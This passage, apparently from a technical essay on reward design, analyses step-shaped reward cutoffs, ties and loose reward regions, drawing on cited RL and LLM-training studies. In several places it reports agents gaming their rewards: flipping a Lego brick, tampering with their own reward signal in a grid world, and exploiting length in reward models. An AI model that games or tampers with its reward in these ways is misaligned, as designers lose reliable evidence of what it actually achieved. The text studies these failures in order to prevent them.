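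The baseline and the critic can still produce updates when every return is zero, but those updates needn't lead back to the cutoff. Kumar and colleagues examined the critic in one actor-critic run about 20 epochs before the reward disappeared. With two auctions left, a losing bid was really worth about 10, because the agent could still win the last auction, and a bid just above 5 was worth about 15. The critic estimated these values at about 0 and −5. It left out almost all of the payment at the end of the episode, so it counted a win only as a cost of 5. Its estimate still changed abruptly at the cutoff, but in the wrong direction, which pushed the actor towards losing.

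Several remedies helped:

- **Starting past the cutoff.** With ordinary random starting weights, 23 of 27 runs earned exactly zero in every epoch. Starting at a bid of 10 gave the agents something to learn from but didn't prevent later collapse.
- **Limiting the size of each update.** All 18 REINFORCE runs then kept a high reward for 1,000 epochs. Of nine actor-critic runs, six did, two collapsed and one stayed low.
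- **Smoothing the network's output.** The original output function has a flat stretch where changing the weights has no effect. Replacing it with a smooth curve rescued all the REINFORCE runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and all the actor-critic runs at 10⁻⁷, at least for 500 epochs.

Combining the last two kept 17 of 18 REINFORCE runs at a high reward, but five of nine actor-critic runs still collapsed. Smaller updates can't help much when the critic assigns a higher value to losing than to winning, because they only slow the collapse.

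A "high" result requires an average of only 5 out of a possible 25 over the last 100 epochs, although most of the REINFORCE runs with both remedies reached about 20. The networks were tiny, and the rival never changed its bid. The experiments do show that an agent that finds a region may not stay there, even with a fixed cutoff and a fixed rival.

Language models can lose their learning signal in a similar way when the reward is a pass-or-fail rule, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses groups of eight to explain that if all the answers pass or all fail, every reward equals the average and the group produces no update. If each answer passes independently with probability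 p, the chance of such a group is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no update at the worst point of training. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes scoring every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. A group of eight failures then makes those answers less likely and others more likely, but it still contains no example of a correct answer.

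### Ties inside a region

Once an agent stays within a high-reward region, the reward gives it no reason to prefer one behavior there over another. Every gap of 30 m or more earns a reward of 10, so gaps of 35 m, 60 m and 300 m are tied. The gap the car keeps then depends on other factors, such as a small extra term in the reward, the starting weights, or the order of the training examples.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how sensitive this makes the final behaviour. If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, adjusting rewards by up to 0.01 changes the optimal values by at most 0.1. But when actions tie, even a very small adjustment can change which policy is best.

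The proof starts from two tied actions, say keeping 35 m and keeping 60 m. Xu raises the value of the second by a tiny amount ε, then works backwards to find a reward function that would produce those values, which differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. An arbitrarily small change in reward can therefore make 60 m strictly better, and a car that had settled on 35 m should switch completely to 60 m. If the policy picks at random among k tied actions, the same change moves a share (k − 1)/k of its probability onto one of them, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten.

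Xu's theorem assumes the reward is continuous in states and actions. This holds automatically for language models, because they choose from a finite vocabulary up to a maximum length, and any function on a finite set is continuous. A reward that jumps at a gap of 30 m isn't continuous if the gap can take any value. Gaps of 35 m and 60 m earn the same reward whether or not the theorem applies, and a bonus of 0.001 for either would break the tie.

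Xu argues that pass-or-fail rewards make ties far more common, because a huge number of different answers earn the same reward of 1. The randomness of training then keeps nudging the model slightly, which could explain why repeated runs end in different places, though Xu gives no experimental evidence for this. Xu also trained two language models that were identical except for a slight change to one of their three reward models, and their scores on safety and human-values tests differed widely. A single pair of runs can't separate the effect of the changed reward from ordinary variation between runs.

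Experiments by Fu and colleagues, which Xu reviews, give better evidence of what happens inside a region. They trained language models to get maths problems right, with no reward for following instructions on things like format or length. For one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that followed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. A correct answer received the same reward whether or not its format was right, so the reward did nothing to preserve instruction-following.

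Designers can use the same sensitivity on purpose. Xu cites a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token (roughly, a word or part of a word) by which the answer misses a requested length. Among correct answers, only this small penalty changes the reward, yet the models learned to match the requested length and reasoned more accurately than a version with a hard limit on length.

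A more general remedy is entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The best policy then spreads its probability over all good actions. Xu proves that if rewards change by at most δ, the share of probability that moves is at most δ / (2α(1 − γ)), where α is the weight on the bonus. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 5% for α = 1 and 50% for α = 0.1. The drawback is that the agent also takes some actions that it rates as slightly worse. A stable policy can also still be a bad one, as when a car picks at random between 35 m and 300 m and the designer would have been unhappy with 300 m.

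### The case for flat rewards

Some designers want the reward to be flat inside a region so that the agent has no incentive to go past a sufficient level. Under the gap rule, the car gains nothing by widening the gap beyond 30 m. If it instead earned a third of a point for every metre of gap, it would earn 10 points at 30 m and 100 at 300 m, and it would keep dropping back for as long as the extra reward exceeded the reward it lost by making less progress.

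The lack of signal inside a region matters most when the reward is only roughly right. A learned reward model for chatbots typically scores each answer on a continuous scale, and training pushes the chatbot towards whatever raises the score, such as length. Wang and Xiong cite work by Singhal and colleagues, who found that rewarding only longer answers could do about as well as using a learned reward model. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is complete, padding a complete answer earns nothing more.

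Wang and Xiong give a slightly different argument for the yes-or-no verdicts in AutoRule. Deciding whether an answer satisfies a rule is easier than grading it on a fine scale, so the checking model should make fewer mistakes for the chatbot to exploit.

AutoRule tests for reward hacking by training an 8-billion-parameter model with its rules for two passes over the data and comparing it with three versions trained without them. All four did about equally well at first on questions like those in training. After step 52, two of the comparison versions got worse, while the AutoRule model and the third comparison version, which was tuned to control answer length, held steady. On a separate set of questions, the AutoRule model finished about 5 percentage points ahead of all three.

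These results favour AutoRule as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of yes-or-no verdicts. The version with length control and no rules also avoided the decline on familiar questions. AutoRule's reward wasn't flat, because the model could still raise the learned part of it. The checking model also had to reject any answer that wasn't concise, which directly blocks the best-known exploit. Two variants that dropped the conciseness requirement, the scaling of the rule score, or both won 14.5% and 16.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 after adjustment for length, compared with 21.6% for the full method and 16.8% for the best version without rules. Wang and Xiong didn't compare yes-or-no verdicts with graded ones on the same rules, which would have tested the effect directly.

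## Why the best policy sits just past the cutoff

The progress penalty of 1 per metre breaks the tie between gaps of 30 m or more in favour of the shortest. So if the car can hold its gap exactly, the best gap past the cutoff is 30 m.

For some cars, even reaching 30 m isn't worthwhile. Suppose a car would keep a gap of p metres if there were no gap rule, and loses 1 in progress for each metre it adds. Its reward at a gap of m is then:

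reward = B · 1[m ≥ c] − k · (m − p), for m ≥ p

Here B is the jump (10), c is the cutoff (30 m) and k is the loss per metre (1). If p is below 30 m, any gap between p and 30 m loses progress without earning the jump, and any gap above 30 m loses more progress than 30 m does for the same jump of 10. The best gap is therefore either p or exactly 30 m.

| Gap without the rule | Reward for staying there | Reward for moving to 30 m | Best gap |
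|---|---|---|---|
| 28 m | 0 | 8 | 30 m |
| 22 m | 0 | 2 | 30 m |
| 20 m | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 12 m | 0 | −8 | 12 m |

A car that starts more than 10 m short of the cutoff gives up, because the jump in reward no longer makes up for the distance. In general, cars give up when they start more than B/k short. In a large fleet with varied preferences, no car would keep a gap between 20 m and 30 m, and many would keep a gap of exactly 30 m, much as taxpayers cluster beside a notch in a tax schedule.

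This is a poor result for the designer because the rule moves back the car at 28 m, which was already nearly far enough away, but doesn't affect the tailgater at 12 m.

*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) reports that agents in a simulated movement task failed more often to reach the required final state when the penalty for moving was ten times the value derived from the paper's theorem, perhaps because the penalty outweighed the reward for arriving. When the penalty was a tenth of that value, the agents didn't economise on their actions.

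### A margin for scatter

A real car can't hold a gap exactly. If it aims for an average gap of m and the actual gap scatters around m with standard deviation s, its average reward is the smoothed step minus the cost of progress:

J(m) = B · Φ((m − c) / s) − k · m

The term k · p is the same for every m, so it drops out. At the best gap, one more metre would gain exactly as much as it costs. Setting the slope of J to zero gives:

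φ(z) = k · s / B, where z = (m − c) / s

Here z is the distance past the cutoff in standard deviations. The height of the bell curve is φ(z) = 0.399 · exp(−z²/2), so:

z = √( 2 · ln( 0.399 · B / (k · s) ) )

The margin in metres is z times s. With s = 0.5 m, k · s / B is 0.05 and z is 2.04, so the car aims for 31.02 m and falls short of 30 m 2.1% of the time.

| Scatter s | z | Margin past 30 m | Time spent below 30 m | Furthest shortfall worth closing |
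|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 10 m |
| 0.1 m | 2.72 | 0.27 m | 0.3% | 9.7 m |
| 0.5 m | 2.04 | 1.02 m | 2.1% | 8.8 m |
| 2 m | 1.18 | 2.35 m | 12% | 6.4 m |

The last column shows the give-up point with scatter included. At s = 0.5 m, crossing brings an expected reward of 9.79 out of 10, and the margin uses up 1.02 of that. Crossing is therefore worthwhile only if getting to the cutoff uses up less than the remaining 8.77.

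The equation for z also has a negative solution, which marks the farthest point short of the cutoff where a car that learns by small steps can start without retreating. At s = 0.5 m, that point is only 1.02 m from the cutoff, although crossing would be worthwhile from as far as 8.8 m away.

A more precise car stays closer to the line because it needs the margin only to allow for scatter, and each metre of margin reduces the progress reward by 1. For a car with a scatter of 0.1 m, a margin of 1.02 m would be ten standard deviations. Cutting it to 0.27 m gains 0.75 in progress reward and loses only about 0.03 in expected reward from the higher chance of ending up on the wrong side of the line.

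As control improves and s falls from 2 m to 0.1 m, the car breaks the 30 m rule far less often, but its average gap shrinks from 32.35 m to 30.27 m. If the designer really wanted a gap of more than 30 m, the driving gets worse even though the breach rate improves.

Learned controllers keep margins of this kind. In *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (2022), agents had to keep a room's temperature within comfort limits and lost reward when a noisy reading fell outside them. When the limits tightened, the agents usually stayed clear of them by heating or cooling slightly more than necessary. An optimiser given the noise in advance could instead time its heating to stay within the limits.

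A theoretical result in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) is consistent with this. The paper studies controllers that learn how a system behaves while obeying safety constraints. Its guarantee allows a shortfall from the best achievable performance, and this shortfall grows in proportion to the noise. Without noise, the designer can make the allowed shortfall as small as they like.

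### When scatter or the jump is large

The margin grows with scatter up to a point, then shrinks. For B = 10 and k = 1, it peaks at 2.42 m when s is also 2.42 m. Beyond that, extra margin does so little to keep the car above the cutoff that the best policy uses less of it. At s = 3 m, the margin is 2.27 m and the car spends 23% of its time below the cutoff.

If s is more than 0.399 · B/k, or 3.99 m here, there is no best gap near the cutoff. The ramp is steepest at the cutoff, where it rises by 0.399 · B/s per metre. With s = 4 m this is slightly less than 1, so every extra metre loses more reward than it gains, wherever the car is. The best policy is then to ignore the rule and stay at p.

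Raising the jump strongly affects which cars cross the cutoff but only slightly affects how far past it they go. With s = 0.5 m, raising B from 10 to 100 moves the give-up point from 8.8 m short of the cutoff to 98 m short, which is further than any car can be. But the margin depends on the square root of a logarithm of B, so it grows only from 1.02 m to 1.48 m, and a designer who wants cars at 45 m can't get them there by raising the jump at 30 m.

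*Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone experiment that fits this pattern. The drone had to hook an object, and the reward penalised abrupt changes in its actions only when they exceeded a threshold. Lowering the threshold made the trained drone fly more smoothly, with only minor effects on the task reward, while changing the penalty's weight made little difference to smoothness. The drone also completed the task with a penalty weight of 2.0, more than three times the total weight of the hooking reward, presumably because it could avoid the penalty by staying under the threshold.

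### Limit or price

A jump works as a limit if it is larger than the most an agent could save by breaking the rule. Otherwise, the agent breaks the rule whenever doing so saves more than the jump. In the car example, a car can save at most 30, by driving bumper to bumper. A jump of 10 is therefore too small to work as a limit, but any jump above 30 is large enough, as long as there is no scatter.

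*Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Control under Physical Constraints* (2025) deliberately capped a quantity computed for each action. Any action that reached the cap earned a penalty lower than every other possible reward. Each episode was a single action, so the best policy could never include a forbidden one. In a longer task, one breach can increase the rewards from many later steps, so the penalty has to outweigh the total gain. According to the paper, the method extends to such tasks if the designer knows the bounds of the reward.

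With scatter, the car weighs the risk of a breach against the reward it gives up for more room, however large the finite jump is, because a car with bell-curve errors can always lower that risk by leaving more room. At s = 0.5 m, getting breaches down to one in a million would take a jump of about 100,000, and even then the car's margin would be only 2.4 m.

The switch from price to limit can be sharp. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents on a grid-world task with a locked door, and also let them tamper with their own reward by pressing a control. The experiment charged them a fixed cost per press, with 20 training runs at each cost:

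| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Median episode length late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps |

On a smaller grid, the calculated threshold for the pressing penalty was 0.0114. With a penalty of 0.01, just below that threshold, the best policy would press once at the start of an episode. But the trained agents pressed on 4.3% of steps throughout long episodes and usually failed the task. With a penalty of 0.1, they nearly stopped pressing. A designer who sets the penalty slightly too low may therefore get much worse behaviour than the best policy would suggest.

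A penalty that grows with the size of the breach has a different threshold. Suppose the car loses w for every metre it is short of 30 m, with no jump at the cutoff. Without scatter, it moves to 30 m if w is above 1, however far away it starts, and doesn't move if w is below 1. Control engineers call a graded penalty above such a threshold an exact penalty, because it gives the same solution as a strict constraint whenever the constraint can be met. With scatter, the car falls short a fraction k/w of the time, regardless of s. At w = 10 that is 10%, and a more precise car falls short by less, but just as often.

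In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) measured how a graded penalty affected the heating of a simulated house in Brussels. The controllers were penalized for the cost of electricity and for every degree outside the comfort bounds, with twelve weights on discomfort from 0.02 to 2. At the lowest weights, the best policy was not to heat at all, which produced 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort per 14-day episode, or an average of about 7 °C outside the bounds. The controllers started heating at weights of around 0.1 or lower, and most of the change in energy use occurred between 0.05 and 0.4.

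The team also trained controllers that treated the bounds as a strict constraint. These results are for soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and for model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a model of the building:

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, strict constraint | 2.30 | 4.3 |
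| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC, strict constraint | 2.81 | 7.5 |

The agent could not fully satisfy the strict constraint, because an episode could begin outside the bounds and the house had no cooling. The learning algorithm for the strict version raises the weight on discomfort as long as any discomfort remains. In every run the weight therefore rose to its maximum of 100, so in practice the constraint worked as a very large penalty on discomfort.

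The strict version also used much more energy for each kelvin-hour of discomfort it avoided. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one kelvin-hour took between 0.0004 and 0.003 kWh/m². Going from a weight of 2 to the strict version took 0.069 kWh/m² per kelvin-hour avoided with MPC and 0.13 with SAC. A limit prevents an agent from giving up, but it may also make the agent use a lot of energy to avoid breaches that hardly matter to the designer.

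### How much harm it does

The harm from settling at a cutoff is the difference between the designer's objective at the intended behaviour and its value where the agent actually ends up:

harm = F(intended behaviour) − F(behaviour at the cutoff)

The same difference between the two behaviours can be harmless or dangerous. In the car example, suppose both cars brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car starts braking 1.5 seconds after the one in front. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of 1.5 seconds times its speed. At 15 m/s that is 22.5 m, so a car following at 30 m stops with 7.5 m to spare. At 30 m/s it is 45 m, so a car following at 30 m hits the one ahead with a speed difference of 12 m/s (43 km/h). The reward is 10 per step in both cases.

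The harm from breaching the rule also depends on where the cutoff is. At 15 m/s, the car with a scatter of 2 m spends 12% of its time below the 30 m cutoff, but it can still stop in time from any gap down to 22.5 m. If the cutoff were 22.5 m, every breach would risk a crash.

An agent that settles just past a cutoff does no harm if the cutoff is well placed. Wulff and Lasheen (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*, describe agents that tune one of the accelerators that feed the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The machine splits each bunch of protons into three, and the agents adjust its settings until the three new bunches match. The penalty for each step shrinks each time the mismatch falls below a cutoff, and getting below the last cutoff earns the agent a reward of 100 and ends the episode.

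The agents therefore have no reason to improve on a result that barely passes. But Wulff and Lasheen set the last cutoff at the quality they wanted. In simulated tests, the differences in bunch intensity stayed below 2.5% of the mean, within the collider's 10% limit. The agents succeeded in all 50 test episodes for each of two tuning tasks, taking 3.6 and 1.6 steps on average. In early trials, agents also reached the optimum faster with the stepped reward than with comparable continuous rewards. CERN has used the system in operation since 2023.

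### Jets above an altitude cutoff

In one case, Bewley and colleagues found that a learned tree reproduced a cutoff from the designers' own reward. Besides Chase, they tested the formation-flying task Follow and a task called Land, in which a jet had to approach a runway. Each run used 1,000 preferences over 200 flights, and the team repeated every run ten times.

The agent planned its flights by using a learned model of the jet's motion to compare sequences of ten actions. It carried out the first action of the best sequence, then planned again. A planner like this can discover a cutoff that a learner following slopes in the reward would miss, provided at least one of the sequences it samples crosses it.

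Each cell in the table shows the median loss over ten runs, followed by the loss in the best run. Losses are scaled so that 100% is the loss from flying at random.

| Task | Neural network | Tree grown by error count | Tree grown by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.0%, −1.0% | 12.0%, 5.7% | 28.4%, 15.8% |
| Chase | −3.0%, −5.1% | 4.0%, −1.1% | 12.6%, 6.5% |
| Land | 1.4%, −3.0% | 5.0%, 1.1% | 6.2%, 1.0% |

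A negative number means that the agent scored higher on the true reward than an agent that planned with the true reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest that some learned rewards may guide the planner better than the true one does. The trees' disadvantage against neural networks was largest in Follow, where the true reward has no jumps, and smallest in Land, where it has four. This fits the idea that trees suit stepped objectives, but the three tasks differ in too many other ways to establish it. With either kind of model, performance didn't drop much until about 20% of the preferences were wrong.

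In Chase, the agent trained on the best error-count tree stayed just above an altitude of 50 in all but 8 of 500 flights. The agent trained on a variance tree kept to the cutoff less precisely, and in its low flights it often failed to close in on the other jet.

Flying at 51 wasn't an exploit, since the designers had chosen that cutoff themselves. In a later paper, Bewley and colleagues describe staying above 50 as the most safety-critical part of the task and count it as a success for the tree. The jet's incentives also differ from the car's, because the true reward for Chase doesn't penalize height itself. All else equal, 51 and 500 score the same. The jet probably flew low because its target did, and the cutoff stopped it from following any lower.

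A pilot who objected that 51 leaves no room for error would be criticising the true reward, which stands in for the pilot's judgement in these experiments. The penalty of 100 is high, but incurring it could still increase the total reward. Episodes last 20 steps without discounting, so the jet would benefit from dipping below 50 for one step if that brought it 10 units closer to its ideal distance for the next 11 steps. It would gain 110 from being closer and lose 100 to the penalty.

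The true reward for Land has the same structure as the car's problem. It falls by 0.05 for each unit of altitude, and by 10 if the agent drops below 0.6, which means touching the ground before the runway. That penalty of 10 equals the penalty for 200 units of altitude, so the give-up point is far away. In this task, agents trained on learned rewards flew somewhat higher above the cutoff than agents trained on the true reward.

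The more worrying cutoff in the Chase tree is its lowest one for distance, which is 43.3 when the ideal is 20. If distance were the only feature, a jet at 43 would earn the same as one at 20, although the true reward is 23 lower at every step, or 460 over an episode. If closing in had carried a penalty, the best policy would have been to stop just inside 43.3. The agents evidently did better than that, since this tree had a loss of −1.1%, perhaps because it also tests whether the jet is closing in.

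In the single-step leaf for distances above 73, an agent could even have earned reward by staying away from its target. The low overall loss suggests that this rarely happened, if at all.

### Recent evidence from control

The arithmetic implies that agents will settle at badly placed cutoffs as readily as at good ones. Recent control studies support this only indirectly, and none of those discussed here shows an agent settling at a cutoff its designers considered wrong.

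Some designers guard against this. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) trains delivery-style drones to keep apart in city airspace. Its reward penalises undesirable speeds, and the designers added offsets to the speed limits in the formula to prevent drones from reaching the exact minimum or maximum. The offsets move each cutoff inward, so a drone that settles at the new cutoff is still some way from the real limit.

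The heating study by Liebeskind and colleagues includes a similar allowance. Its conventional baseline controller aims for 0.2 °C above the lower comfort bound, a margin that comes with the benchmark. An engineer chose this margin in advance, but a learning agent would have to work it out from how much the temperature varies and the price of heat.

The closest case to unwanted settling is a 30-day test of a learning controller in an occupied house, reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025). Indoor temperature averaged 18.3 °C under the learning controller, 19.1 °C under model predictive control and 19.9 °C under a constant setting. A standard comfort formula predicted that 14% of people would be dissatisfied under the learning controller, against 7.3% under the constant setting. The occupants reported discomfort three times, first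 on the second day, when the temperature dropped and the controller quickly gave more weight to comfort.

One analysis estimated the learning controller's energy saving at 20.9%, with an uncertainty range of 2.6% to 38.4%. Another, which related energy use to the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature, estimated it at 8.0%. Much of the larger saving may therefore have come from keeping the house colder. This is consistent with an agent saving energy at the expense of comfort, but the average temperature of 18.3 °C doesn't show that the controller was holding the house at a lower limit. The controller was also still learning during the trial, and the researchers think a longer trial might have improved comfort.

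## Regions wider than the designer pictured

The car that stops at 30 m and the jet that levels off above 50 both end up next to a threshold in the reward function, but agents can also profit where a threshold is missing. Each test on the path to a leaf bounds the leaf's region on only one side, and the region stays open on every side that no test bounds.

### Counting the open sides

Suppose the following car measures ten features: gap, speed, closing speed, acceleration, steering angle, position in the lane, heading, tyre grip, visibility and distance to the car behind. The designer's tree tests only the first three, and its best leaf is:

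gap ≥ 30 and speed < 20 and closing speed < 2 → 10

The region where the car earns 10 is limited along only three of the ten features, and only at one end of each. It therefore has three sides, whereas a region closed at both ends along all ten features would have 20. The tree never tests the other seven features, so the car earns 10 in this region whether it keeps to its lane or straddles two, and whether it drives forwards or slides sideways.

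When a leaf leaves seven features untested, most of its region is untried. If each feature's range is divided into ten bands, those seven features alone allow 10⁷ combinations. A set of 4,000 recorded steps can include at most 0.04% of them, but the leaf assigns the same reward to them all.

Many of these combinations can't occur or don't matter. In the maze used by Bewley and Lecue, the food fills the corner where both coordinates are at least 8, and the rule for it needs no upper limits because the maze ends at 10. A missing limit causes trouble when it lets in outcomes that the designer would dislike and that the agent can reach with less effort than the intended behaviour takes.

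A loose region is a high-reward region that extends beyond the situations the designer meant to reward. It can arise because the reward function lacks a test that would exclude the unwanted behaviour. If every recorded driver kept to the lane, a learning program won't add a test on lane position, because the test would put all the steps on the same side and improve nothing. Designers who write rules by hand leave tests out for a similar reason, since the drivers they picture already keep to their lanes. The agent has no habit of keeping to its lane, and it settles in whichever part of the region is easiest to reach.

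### Four simulated tasks

Bewley and Lecue encountered loose regions in several experiments. For each of four tasks, they trained a "pilot" agent on a hand-written reward and recorded its episodes. Then either the 62 survey participants or a scoring program that used the hand-written reward compared pairs of recordings. In other runs, the program or a single person compared the new agent's episodes while it was training. Each learned reward was based on about 600 comparisons.

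The table shows how well agents trained on the learned trees did on the hand-written reward:

| Task | Features | Program, pilot's recordings | Survey, pilot's recordings | Program, during training | One person, during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: swing a pole upright and hold it | 4 | Matched the pilot | Slightly below the program's result | Slightly better than with recordings | Not run |
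| LunarLander: land a craft gently on a pad | 10 | Slightly below the pilot | Slightly below the program's result | Slightly worse than with recordings | Crashed, then succeeded in a second run |
| FoodLava: cross a maze to reach food | 4 | Slightly below the pilot | Failed | Slightly better than with recordings | Sometimes stopped short, then succeeded in a second run |
| RoboCar: drive around obstacles to a goal | 11 | Matched the pilot | Failed | Slightly worse than with recordings | Not run |

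In the maze, the highest-reward region was too large in three of the four settings. With the program's answers on the pilot's recordings, it extended too far down, and some agents stopped just below the food. With the survey's answers, it covered the entire upper third of the maze, about 33 square units, although the food takes up only 4. Most recorded routes that reached the upper third went on to the food, so averaging credit over the steps rewarded the whole area. The agents learned to get through most of the maze and then had no incentive to go further. With one person's answers during training, the region covered the food but extended past its edges, and the agent sometimes stopped outside the food.

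An agent loses nothing under the learned reward by stopping short of the food. If it enters the top region after 50 of its 200 steps, it collects the top reward for the remaining 150 steps whether it walks on to the food or stands still. The hand-written reward gives 1 for each step in the food, so an agent that stops short gets 0.

In the first LunarLander run with one person's feedback, the tree gave a high reward for being near the ground at any vertical speed, even though vertical velocity was one of the environment's ten features. The agent kept descending fast and crashed.

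Diving could even earn more reward than landing, because Bewley and Lecue had switched off the rule that ends an episode after a crash. A craft on the ground could go on collecting reward until step 300. If a gentle descent takes 150 steps and a dive takes 60, the dive leaves 240 steps near the ground instead of 150, and so collects 60% more reward there.

RoboCar's tree from the survey sensibly gave the highest reward for being within 1.16 of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. Beyond that distance, it penalised the car for leaving a corridor between −1.64 and 1.68 on the map's vertical axis. The car always starts at 0 on that axis, facing right, and the goal appears at random. Goals ahead of the car are easier to reach, so most successful recordings showed it driving straight on. The tree therefore treated driving straight on as good in itself, which is the causal confusion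 described earlier. The resulting corridor was too narrow for many routes to the goal and unlimited in length.

The agent learned within 50 episodes to avoid the penalised regions, and this cut its exploration short. Its visits to the goal peaked around episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined. Bewley and Lecue compared two late episodes that both ranked in the top 10% by learned reward. The car reached the goal in one but drove straight ahead with the goal behind it in the other.

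The same tree never tested whether the car was touching an obstacle, although that was one of its 11 features. Bewley and Lecue aren't sure why, but suggest that the participants may not have penalised collisions consistently. None of the trees that were learned from people tested an action, such as throttle or steering, so every region included all values of those features.

### The same feedback over more of training

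In the first runs with one person's feedback, the comparisons stopped after 100 episodes. The agent then trained on the fixed tree for another 300 episodes in the maze or 100 in LunarLander, and its score on the hand-written reward gradually fell.

For the second runs, Bewley and Lecue kept the number of comparisons but continued them until episode 300 of 400 in the maze and episode 190 of 200 in LunarLander. Their schedule puts more comparisons in later batches. If feedback ends at episode N, the number of comparisons made by episode n is roughly:

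600 × n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

By episode 100, the first runs had used all 600 comparisons, while the second maze run had used only about 66 and the second LunarLander run about 165. In the second runs, the person could therefore use most of the comparisons on habits that the agent developed later. When the agent stopped short of the food, the person could prefer an episode in which it reached the food, and the program could then use that preference to move the border.

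The top region in the maze shrank to fit inside the food, and the agent reliably entered it. In LunarLander, the new tree rewarded slow vertical movement and penalised descents faster than 0.55 in the simulator's units. The agent braked as it came down and landed softly. Both agents nearly matched the pilot, with no late decline.

Each task had only one repaired run, and the person giving feedback was one of the researchers, who had already seen the first attempt fail. The LunarLander result is also a weaker test than it looks, because its tree was fixed for only the last ten episodes, compared with 100 for the maze. That gave the LunarLander agent little time to find any remaining loopholes.

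Stopping feedback early doesn't always leave a loose region. A separate maze run, in which the scoring program gave the answers and also stopped at episode 100, produced the borders of 7.95 and 8.06 mentioned earlier. The program had split a region, merged it and split it again at a different value in the last few batches. The border at 7.95 lets in a strip 0.05 wide, about 2% of the region. In the survey's version of the maze, about 88% of the high-reward region lay outside the food.

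### A track without ends

A missing test can go unnoticed as long as the agent stays in familiar conditions. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown show this in CartPole, a standard task in which a cart slides along a track while balancing a pole. The intended reward was 1 per step while the pole stayed within 12° of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. The learning program had no direct access to this reward and was trained only on 2,000 reward-based comparisons between recordings of a cart moving at random.

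By the time a cart moving at random runs off the track, its pole has usually long since fallen, so a test on the pole's angle already explains most of the preferences and a test on position adds little. The learned tree, which had three tests and four leaves, sorted situations mostly by angle and had no cutoff for the ends of the track. Its high-reward region covered roughly every situation in which the pole was upright, wherever the cart was.

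Kalra and Brown then trained agents on the learned rewards and scored them on the intended one, where the maximum was 200. Some tests started the cart within 0.05 of the centre, as in the recordings, and others between 2.35 and 2.45, at the edge of the permitted track. The scores are averages over ten training runs:

| Reward used in training | Start near the centre | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
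| Tree, using only the likeliest leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, blending its leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| Intended reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

The tree looked perfect when the agents started at the centre of the track. When they started at the edge, they still tried to balance the pole but didn't stay on the permitted part. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment", by analogy with a software bug that produces no error message.

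A few better runs inflate the neural network's average distance from the edge, which is 20.7. Averaging only the middle half of the results gives 8.8, about the same as for the trees. The tree was also too small to describe the intended region, because each path had only two tests, which can close at most two of the region's four sides. But the network had no such limit and also failed, so the main fault was in the data, and a bigger tree would probably have failed too.

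The fault was visible in the tree before any agent had trained on it, but Kalra and Brown had to train agents and start them at the edge to check the network for a fault.

### Loose rules written by hand

Designers leave out tests even when the whole rule fits on one line. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. One version of the reward paid fixed amounts for progress:

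| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingertips inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

According to the paper, the 3 cm condition is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But while designing these rewards, the team found that an agent flipped the brick over instead of holding it, because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point.

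The story is now a well-known example of reward hacking, though it is often told in a slightly different form. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) says the agent was rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, which suggests that more height earned more reward. Krakovna later clarified in a comment on it that the agent received a fixed reward once the bottom face was above 3 cm. This agrees with the amounts that Popov and colleagues list, so the Lego case involves a cutoff.

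When a brick is upright, its bottom face can rise only if the whole brick does, but turning the brick over raises that face without picking the brick up. The rule didn't check the brick's orientation or whether the gripper was holding it. It also accepted any grip, and Popov and colleagues report agents that lifted the brick in a way that made stacking impossible.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. They point out that it's easy to miss one of these conditions. Some newer robot benchmarks include such tests from the start. In *RobotWorld* (2026), a task that involves putting down a mug checks that the mug is near the centre of the table, that it touches the table and that the gripper has let go.

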